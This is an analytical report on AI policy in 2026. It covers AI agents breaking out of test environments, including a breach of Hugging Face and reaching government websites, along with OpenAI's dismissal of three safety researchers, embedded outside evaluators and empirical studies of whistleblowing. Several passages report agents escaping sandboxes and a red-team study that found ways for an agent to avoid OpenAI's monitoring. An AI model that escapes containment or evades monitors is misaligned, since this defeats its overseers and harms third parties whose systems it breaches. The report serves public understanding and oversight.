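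Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny to continue. It was also fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of Trump's task force, and the president can now dismiss the agency's commissioners at will. These circumstances make the agency's motives harder to judge from outside, but they don't make the subpoenas improper, since the incidents gave the agency good reason to ask questions.

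States and private litigants also acted under existing law. Florida, for example, sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

### The new majorities in Congress

Democrats won control of both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that they would need to "plant new forests" to print all their subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies, data centres, and the industry's ties with the White House.

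Democrats had not agreed on who would run these investigations. Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become speaker, had declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Some future committee chairs were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer had not said whether he supported one.

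More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined two subjects, so some voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or local construction rather than loss of control. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. It predicts tougher oversight and considers a federal standard possible, though Trump could veto one, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities to override him without Republican votes.

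### Reactions outside the United States

Twenty governments and the European Union adopted "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen. Innovation ministers from the G20 group of large economies issued a statement on emerging technologies and AI the same month, and the Australian parliament received a bill that would create an AI "kill switch". The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September, which Altman attended. ABC News lists speeches to the UN among the ways the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spread their own warnings.

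These measures relate equally to the incidents and to Coxon's warning, since both concerned control of AI systems. Australia had a more direct reason to act than most countries because OpenAI's agents had reached its government's websites. The UN could hear about the danger from the companies' chief executives, so it did not need a warning from a former employee.

The EU's AI Act already covered loss of control over a model, so European regulators could ask about the incidents without new legislation. Britain was in a weaker position. Its government had promised in July 2024 to place binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by early December 2026.

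### Separating the resignation from the incidents

Most of the proposals predated Coxon's resignation. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* described bipartisan talks in Congress in June, before the first incidents became public. By July, Senator Mark Warner had introduced a bill on testing advanced models before release, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. House Democrats were also discussing a bipartisan AI group that month, in case they won the election.

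Two California laws are the clearest example of government action that followed Coxon's posts but probably did not result from them. On 9 September, the day after the posts, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which set up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which set up a register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025 and passed them before their session ended in August 2026, so Coxon cannot have caused their passage. One day of publicity is also unlikely to have decided whether Newsom signed them.

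The wording of official texts suggests that the incidents shaped the government response more than Coxon's resignation did. On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers that train and test advanced agents. The agencies advised companies to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of agents' reach. Both measures directly address what had gone wrong in the incidents. No comparable official text addresses Coxon's distinctive complaint that competition makes responsible development impossible. The closest response was Amodei's essay.

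Coxon's influence appears greater when judged by what people cited. A coalition of campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that "multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts" required a strong response (ARI, 2026). Rozen reported that alarm had grown after Coxon's resignation, and the New York City Council heard him in person. But campaigners' and journalists' accounts do not give officials' own reasons for acting, and the FTC asked for documents about the incidents.

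The timing of the companies' promises is the best evidence that Coxon made a difference. The first incidents had been public since July, and until September OpenAI and Anthropic had responded mainly by pausing some tests and adding safeguards. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and he named Coxon in explaining his views. Anthropic's fourth incident, disclosed during those four days, may also have influenced him. Coxon is probably why the two chief executives spoke when they did, but there is little sign that he changed what any government required of their companies.

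Comparing institutions cannot fully separate the effects of the resignation from those of the incidents, because every government learned of both. The comparison does show again that each response depended heavily on how far the institution had already got. California had finished bills and signed them. The FTC had an open investigation and widened its demands. The Senate had a draft that its own negotiators disputed, and the question of whether federal law should override the states remained unsettled despite the 169 million views.

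## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 29 September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak monitoring of model tests, months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate the break-in. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said they had been doing their jobs, which included talking to outside evaluators (independent organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices). No court or regulator has decided who is right. In the following weeks Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators more access to their work, so it matters whether staff can speak to those evaluators safely.

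### The warnings before the breach

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the two employees wrote in emails that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing their abilities. In a further passage quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures.

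The reporters had seen the messages, so there is good evidence that the employees gave a warning. The claim that nothing changed afterwards has weaker support because it relies on two anonymous sources. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article. He also said that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster.

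Other evidence suggests that the employees were right about the monitoring. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, weeks before the breach, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, for which a METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the monitoring that OpenAI had used in July. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained by practising tasks and getting rewards for success.

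OpenAI later replayed the Hugging Face breach through its new monitors and said they had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. A replay makes a monitor look more effective because its designers already know what to look for. Even so, the result weakens the argument that better monitoring would have made no difference.

### What OpenAI and the researchers say

On 1 October OpenAI said the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had broken company rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 8 October they published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The next day OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety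 concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI had brought in METR and Redwood to examine its records of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was their technical point of contact. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, without identifying a message or a date. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying the company told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. According to the open letter, he had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

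OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It has not published the policies, the material they allegedly shared or the findings of its investigation. Outsiders therefore cannot check the accusation, though a company has legitimate reasons to keep personnel files and trade secrets private. METR, which might know what Korbak told it, declined to comment.

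A more specific account appeared later in October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. It also reports that an OpenAI engineer had recently been arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which may explain why the company was unusually worried about leaks.

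Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for privacy. Here they mainly removed evidence that could have settled the dispute. Greenblatt's employer had been part of the authorised investigation, so contact with him was not suspicious in itself. It would matter if the researchers told him things that the investigation did not cover, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

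Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's inbox. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three advocates for AI whistleblowers, adds that Wang opened a message by accident and reported it within minutes. Her account partly supports OpenAI's statement that the case involved more than contact with evaluators. But if it is complete, dismissal was a severe punishment for a mistake that she reported herself.

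Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, and in July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for this. OpenAI is not known to have dismissed anyone for signing it, so support for a slowdown does not by itself explain why the company chose these three. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the three researchers' own letter and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI said it had shared the memo with staff on 7 October, the day before the researchers posted their letter. The press had already reported the dismissals by then, so the memo is weak evidence of why the company had acted a week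 earlier.

No published evidence connects any of the three researchers to the emails in the *New York Times* article, though the timing of their dismissal also raises the suspicion that OpenAI was looking for the newspaper's sources. An investigation that involved searching phones may well have started before the article appeared.

The researchers also said that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, which could be true whichever side is right about the facts. Korbak said he received nothing in writing, and employees who do not know which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal cannot tell which of their own are safe. Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic still spoke to Axios in late November, saying they thought new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may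 be too powerful* (2026).

### Why whistleblower law fits the case badly

Korbak, Balesni and Wang deny that they went around their employer, as most whistleblowers knowingly do, and wrote that they never dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". If that is correct, OpenAI dismissed them for work it had assigned, which legislators do not usually have in mind when they forbid retaliation. If OpenAI is correct, the three gave confidential information to private organisations, which American whistleblower laws seldom protect.

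The main difficulty is that the information went to METR and Redwood, which are neither government bodies nor part of OpenAI. California's SB 53 and section 1102.5 of its labour code protect reports to officials or to certain people inside the company, so a conversation with METR or Redwood is probably not a protected disclosure under either law. Senator Grassley's proposed federal act would not change this. Campaigners have asked Congress to protect evaluators who report a developer, but the OpenAI case raises the question of how to protect employees who report to an evaluator.

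The European Union's directive covers only people with the necessary link to EU law, and they too are expected to report to their employer or a public authority before going elsewhere. An evaluator could qualify as part of an internal channel if the company had appointed it to receive reports, but OpenAI brought METR in only to investigate an incident.

The researchers might have a stronger claim over anything they told their own managers. If one of them, while investigating the attack, had told a manager that OpenAI was failing to follow its published safety framework, this would be a report of lawbreaking, because SB 53 makes the framework binding. Section 1102.5 would protect the report even if making such reports was part of the employee's job. California's 90-day presumption of retaliation would also help, since the 90 days before 1 October go back to early July and cover the whole Hugging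 Face investigation.

OpenAI could rebut the presumption with evidence that it acted for another reason, such as the Signal chats. A court would then have to examine the company's findings, so a lawsuit might reveal more than the public argument has. But the researchers would first need to identify a protected report, and in press accounts they do not claim to have told anyone that OpenAI was breaking the law.

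Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to dismiss people because it believes they may talk to the government. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, the day before the dismissals became public. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI feared what the three researchers, who knew its safety work well, might tell investigators. So far, this theory is based only on the two dates.

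The three might instead claim that their dismissal violated public policy. California courts allow such claims if the policy comes from a statute or constitution. They could cite SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. This would be a difficult argument, because the law does not require developers to have any outside evaluations.

In a more familiar kind of case, a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says he was fired after repeatedly raising concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he sued in a California court in June 2026 and now heads a think tank on AI safety. He does not need to show that the law protects conversations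 with an evaluator, but he still has to prove why he lost his job. None of the three OpenAI researchers is known to have sued by early December.

### The letter from House Democrats

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had been questioning OpenAI since the summer. On 10 August he led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their security failures. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he said both companies' answers were inadequate.

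On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the dismissals. They called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", a term the three had not clearly adopted for themselves. Constantin reports that the members sent 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

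The members also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models on hold until independent oversight was in place.

They also complained that OpenAI's reply to Casar, dated 31 August, had not mentioned the employees' earlier warnings about monitoring. In August 2021, Facebook had similarly given senators none of its studies when they asked for its research on teenagers. In each case, legislators learned from the press within weeks what the company had left out. It is more certain that the disclosures exposed these omissions than that they changed any law, and the omissions give legislators a reason to doubt voluntary answers.

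OpenAI is not known to have answered the letter publicly by early December. The signatories belonged to the House minority and could not compel a response. That will change in January, when Democrats take control of the House and their committee chairs can issue subpoenas. The letter names all three researchers, so the dismissals evidently prompted it, but the earlier correspondence suggests that Casar would have kept pressing OpenAI without the dismissals.

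### The lawsuit by California

The FTC's October subpoenas concerned the security incidents, not the dismissals, as did the most important legal action against OpenAI that autumn, Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November. The suit alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is seeking court orders to change its practices, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

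In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. Bonta also accuses the company of responding to his subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri answered that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had found, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports.

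Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The employees' emails could help him prove this, because they bear on what executives knew before the attack. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, predicted in September that the newspaper report would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit. But Bonta might well have sued without the emails, since he had announced his investigation in September and could rely on OpenAI's own technical report and its answers to his office.

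Four days earlier, four non-profit organisations had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same consumer law. The introduction to their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) also focuses on what the companies' agents did to other organisations.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. On 29 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord, which committed the company to independent audits. Koch argues that OpenAI then contradicted these promises by reportedly dismissing people for sharing information with evaluators. Koch is right if the researchers' account is accurate, but OpenAI could support outside evaluation and still dismiss them if they gave away model designs that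 the evaluators had no need to see.

Anthropic described its arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | Six METR staff, plus other organisations with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's for the METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
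| **Limits on publishing** | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions; other evaluators have more limited rights to publish | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but the November agreement shows that it did not. The promise of access came before the dismissals, so the researchers did not cause it, though the criticism that followed the dismissals would have made excluding METR embarrassing for OpenAI.

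Both companies keep some control over what the public learns. Redactions are reasonable when a report describes a security flaw that others could exploit, but "confidential information" can also cover facts that are merely embarrassing. A delay matters most when a company is about to release the model the evaluators have criticised. The terms do not show how often either company will use these powers, and judging that fairly would require several published reports, preferably including some the company disliked.

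### Whether access can replace whistleblowing

Outside evaluators have some advantages over whistleblowers. They can run their own tests, see evidence beyond what a single employee chose, and publish under their own names without losing their jobs. Before METR published its October report, its researchers spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI now says it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Two employees had reportedly raised concerns about monitoring months before the breach and been told to keep to the schedule.

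However, evaluators are less likely to discover how managers made a decision. METR and Redwood published a report on the Hugging Face attack in August, after what they called a "brief" investigation. The public learned only a month later that executives had been warned and had cited the release schedule as a reason to continue. Tests can reveal that a monitor fails, but proving that someone in charge knew requires a document or a witness. That knowledge can decide a deception or negligence case, and it did much to shape the states' lawsuits against Meta.

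Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look, because a company can hand over every record within the agreed scope while an important problem lies outside it. An employee might mention a failed experiment or an unusual log in conversation, but will be more careful after seeing colleagues dismissed for unexplained communications with an evaluator. The evaluator may not notice that employees are holding back, because it will still receive accurate answers to its questions.

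Anthropic compared METR's staff to the government examiners who work inside large American banks. But bank examiners have legal authority to demand records, while METR has only the access a developer agrees to give. Federal law also bars banks from punishing employees who tell their bank's regulator about a possible violation or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. An AI developer's employee who tells METR the same thing has no equivalent protection.

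Insiders are still needed even when examiners have legal powers. Carmen Segarra worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as an examiner at Goldman Sachs until the Fed dismissed her in 2012. She alleged that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest, and in 2014 ProPublica and *This American Life* published her secret recordings of meetings. The Fed denied her allegations and a judge dismissed her lawsuit, but the recordings let the public hear how supervisors discussed the bank. An evaluator that depends on an AI developer for access has more reason than the Fed to avoid offending the organization it examines, and the evaluator's staff may be the only people who know when it has held back.

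Access for outside evaluators can reduce the need to leak technical findings, but it works best when employees can speak freely to the evaluators, and someone must still be able to report if the arrangement fails. Companies could deal with part of this without waiting for Congress by putting in writing what staff may tell an evaluator, letting them speak without a manager present, and promising not to punish them for doing so in good faith. Legislators could make that promise enforceable by adding approved evaluators to the list of people who may receive a protected disclosure. California's new system for certifying evaluators could identify the approved ones, who would have a duty to protect any trade secrets they hear.

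## What studies of many whistleblowers show

The technology cases are too few and too varied to show how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation, or how much their information helps regulators. Studies of larger groups, mostly people who reported fraud, suggest that retaliation is common and that cash rewards bring in more useful reports. Researchers have seldom looked at whether disclosures lead to new laws.

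### Thirty well-known cases

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), Beri and Baker chose 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to record up to 58 details. The results are ranges where some facts were missing.

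Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half and helped those of at least 17 per cent. Half first reported the problem inside the organisation and half outside it, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to an outsider. In business ethics research, a much larger share of people report internally first. The difference is probably due to the choice of famous cases, since people rarely become famous for an internal report that solves the problem.

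At least 87 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive. At least a third also seemed to have a grudge, and 27 per cent had a financial motive. The last figure is weak evidence of how people would respond to rewards, because only four of the whistleblowers used a procedure that could have paid them. The figure for moral motives may be too high, since whistleblowers have good reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case, but deciding why someone acted still involves much guesswork.

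The sample has other biases, most of which the paper acknowledges. Only 13 per cent of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, but the share among all whistleblowers is probably higher because people who stay anonymous are less likely to appear on such lists. Retaliation may be overrepresented, since a dramatic dismissal makes a better news story. The lists also leave out most people whose reports had no effect and everyone who kept quiet, so the data cannot show what makes a report succeed. Even without these biases, a sample of 30 would give the retaliation figure a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

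### The proposed AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker use their findings to argue for a government office that would receive and investigate tips about the whole AI industry. The office could help enforce domestic safety rules and export controls on AI chips, and an international version could help detect countries that break an agreement on AI.

Their ten recommendations start with money. The office would pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the SEC does. The share might need to exceed the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent, because employees of AI companies can lose very well-paid careers. It should stay below the full penalty, because otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the profit. Penalties should also exceed what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.

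Other recommendations aim to keep whistleblowers safe and earn their trust. The law would forbid retaliation, and people facing threats of violence could enter witness protection. Whistleblowers could submit tips anonymously through a lawyer or a secure website. The office would publicise its work, seek endorsements from officials and industry leaders, and advise employees who were unsure whether they had seen a violation. That advice could be especially useful in AI, where it may be hard to tell whether an unreleased system breaks a rule.

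The office would also need enough staff. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, more than half of them from the two senders described earlier, and paid awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC had only 30 to 50 employees to sort through tips.

The 30 cases support the recommendations on retaliation better than those on rewards. For rewards, the paper relies mainly on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record. The strongest evidence from real cases comes from research on corporate fraud.

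### Who discovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They began with shareholder lawsuits and removed those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. They then read roughly 800 news articles on each case to find out who had first exposed it.

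Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds, more than any other group. Industry regulators and the media exposed 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. The media's share rose to 24 per cent when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" credits only the first person or organization to bring a fraud to light. For Enron, it credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the whistleblower. By the same rule, the *Guardian*'s 2015 article would get the credit for exposing Cambridge Analytica, and Christopher Wylie would get none. The method may understate what employees contribute, because some tip off journalists secretly and because later evidence can matter more than the first report.

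The study's best-known result is that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Financial rewards may explain the gap. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered, and such lawsuits are common in healthcare because the government pays for so much of it. Dyck and colleagues checked whether heavy regulation or flatter management could explain the gap, and found that neither did. But healthcare may differ from other industries in ways they did not measure, and employees exposed only 27 of the frauds in total.

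The study found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections for employees made any difference, although its data ended only two years after the Act passed. Only 17 employees' names became public, and 82 per cent of them said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

### A stronger test of rewards

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses a better method to separate the effect of money from differences between industries. The researchers analysed 5,138 False Claims Act lawsuits that whistleblowers filed from 1994 to 2012. Three federal appeals courts made rulings, in 1994, 2002 and 2007, that raised what whistleblowers could expect to earn. One let them claim more in damages than they had first alleged. Each ruling applied only in that court's region, so the researchers could compare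 the change in lawsuits there with the change elsewhere.

Whistleblowers filed 6.9 per cent more lawsuits where the expected rewards had risen. The Justice Department investigated cases there for 36.5 per cent longer on average, which the researchers take as a sign that the information was worth pursuing. The share of lawsuits that the department joined rose by about 3 per cent, as did the share that ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted baseless claims, both shares should have fallen.

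The study also examined what happened to the whistleblowers. According to their lawsuits, companies fired more than a third of the employees who complained, and retaliated in all but 21 per cent of cases. But of 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, 52 per cent found a new job at least as good as the old one. The researchers estimated that whistleblowers' long-term income was up to 8.6 per cent lower than that of similar colleagues, a loss of about $6,500 a year. They estimated the average expected reward at $140,000, enough to cover that loss for about 21 years.

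These results are more encouraging than those of Dyck and colleagues, but the income estimate is rough. Dey and colleagues could not see people's salaries, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. Someone who lost half their pay but stayed in the same house would seem to have lost nothing. Rewards also varied widely around the average, because fewer than 30 per cent of the lawsuits led to a settlement and most of the other whistleblowers received nothing.

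### Penalties and the speed of enforcement

Whistleblowers may also affect what happens once regulators take up a case. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, compared SEC and Justice Department cases over false financial reports with and without a whistleblower. They identified most of the whistleblowers from retaliation complaints to OSHA, the workplace safety agency. There were 658 cases, according to the trade publication CFO, and 22.5 per cent involved a whistleblower. ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017), a university news report, gives these estimates of the average punishment where there was one:

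| | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the company | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties on employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentence | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

The researchers advised caution about the amounts because a few enormous cases distort the averages. Whistleblowers may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavy penalties anyway. The study controlled for many signs of severity, but it could not observe whether officials used a given whistleblower's information.

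The effect on speed is less clear. The published paper found that regulators began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved. An earlier version, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), used 1,133 cases going back to 1978 and found that enforcement as a whole took about ten months longer. Both results can be true, because a case can start sooner and still take longer to finish if investigators have more evidence to examine.

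In 135 of the 148 cases with a whistleblower, the person came forward after the authorities had begun to investigate. Most of these whistleblowers may therefore have helped officials prove the fraud, but they did not reveal it. Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook engineer, played a similar part in the states' case against Meta, testifying to Congress and at trial after the investigation had begun.

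### Changes in companies' behaviour

Researchers have tested in several studies whether whistleblowing deters misconduct. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared companies that had faced an allegation with similar ones that had not. According to Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, the sample was 317 large public companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation between 2003 and 2010. After the allegations, these companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively for at least two years.

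POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* reports that, before the complaints, the accused companies had been more likely than others to misreport. This suggests that many of the complaints had merit, but some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because companies with unusually bad accounts tend to move back towards the average. The sample leaves out whistleblowers who did not file a retaliation complaint, including those whose employers treated them well.

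A reward programme may also deter fraud at companies that never face an allegation. Some states already paid people who exposed fraud at companies in which state pension funds had invested, so the SEC's programme, which began in 2011, should have made less difference to those companies than to others. Berger and Lee (2022) used this difference in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* to estimate that the SEC's programme reduced the probability of fraud by 12 to 22 per cent among companies not already covered by a state programme. They measured fraud with a score, calculated from a company's accounts, that estimates how likely the company is to have manipulated them, rather than by counting actual frauds.

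The largest estimate comes from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) calculated that $1.9 billion in whistleblower settlements deterred enough false billing to save Medicare nearly $19 billion. The figure comes from case studies of successful lawsuits, so the typical lawsuit probably saves much less. In slides from a talk, *Fighting Health Care Fraud*, Leder-Luis (2026) adds that civil lawsuits deter fraud best when large companies commit it. When many small firms commit the fraud, he recommends preventing the payments instead.

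Most of these studies concern reports to officials. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) examines leaks of customer information from banks in tax havens, which resemble the Snowden and Facebook disclosures more than reports to officials do. After the first leak, customers suddenly withdrew deposits from tax havens. The market value of banks known to help with tax evasion fell sharply, while that of banks with no known ties to evasion did not fall. Later leaks had similar but smaller effects. Customers and investors were reacting to a greater risk of being caught under existing tax law, so the leaks could change behaviour without any new rule.

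### The dispute over rewards

Supporters of financial rewards for whistleblowers argue that insiders have information regulators cannot easily get, and that few will risk their careers to share it without payment. Critics fear that rewards will attract false claims, draw employees away from internal reporting channels and waste officials' time. The EU's whistleblower directive does not require member states to offer rewards.

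The research on false claims favours supporters of rewards. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of lawsuits was frivolous in healthcare, where rewards are common, than in other industries, and Dey and colleagues found that higher rewards did not lower the quality of cases. But both studies examined lawsuits, which take money and years of effort to pursue. The False Claims Act also blocks people from copying an earlier lawsuit or relying on facts already public. Sending a tip to the SEC takes almost no money or effort, so an office that accepts tips may attract many more worthless ones.

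Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little damage to compliance as long as they seldom lead to a penalty. If companies expected punishment whatever they did, they would have less reason to obey the law. This is a good argument for investigating tips carefully, but doing so is expensive, and a true warning can get lost among thousands of useless ones. Harry Markopolos, one of the 30 whistleblowers in their sample, repeatedly warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, but the agency failed to stop it.

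Internal reporting matters because a company can often fix a problem faster than a regulator can. Iwasaki (2018), in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, notes that many people have argued that outside rewards could discourage it. But Dey and colleagues found that where rewards rose, the share of whistleblowers who had told their company before suing did not fall. However, they could observe only complaints that ended in a lawsuit, not the much larger number that companies deal with privately.

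*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined those private complaints, using data from a company that runs internal reporting systems. The data covered nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 public companies. The study found that companies with more internal reports tended to have less legal trouble. The researchers summarised an earlier version in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). According to that summary, companies that used their systems one standard deviation more had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements, and they did not have more reports to regulators.

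This result does not prove that internal reports prevent lawsuits, because the companies that used their internal reporting systems most were also more profitable and better governed, and well-run companies may have fewer legal problems anyway. It does weaken the idea that a company should worry when its employees speak up. It also suggests that the counts of internal complaints that campaigners want AI developers to publish would be easy to misread, since a low count could mean either that little was wrong or that staff did not trust the system.

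Companies' objections to the SEC programme deserve some scepticism. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) describes research finding that companies that lobbied over the programme had weaker internal compliance systems than those that did not. American share prices rose relative to foreign ones around the key dates in the programme's creation, which suggests that investors expected it to do more good than harm.

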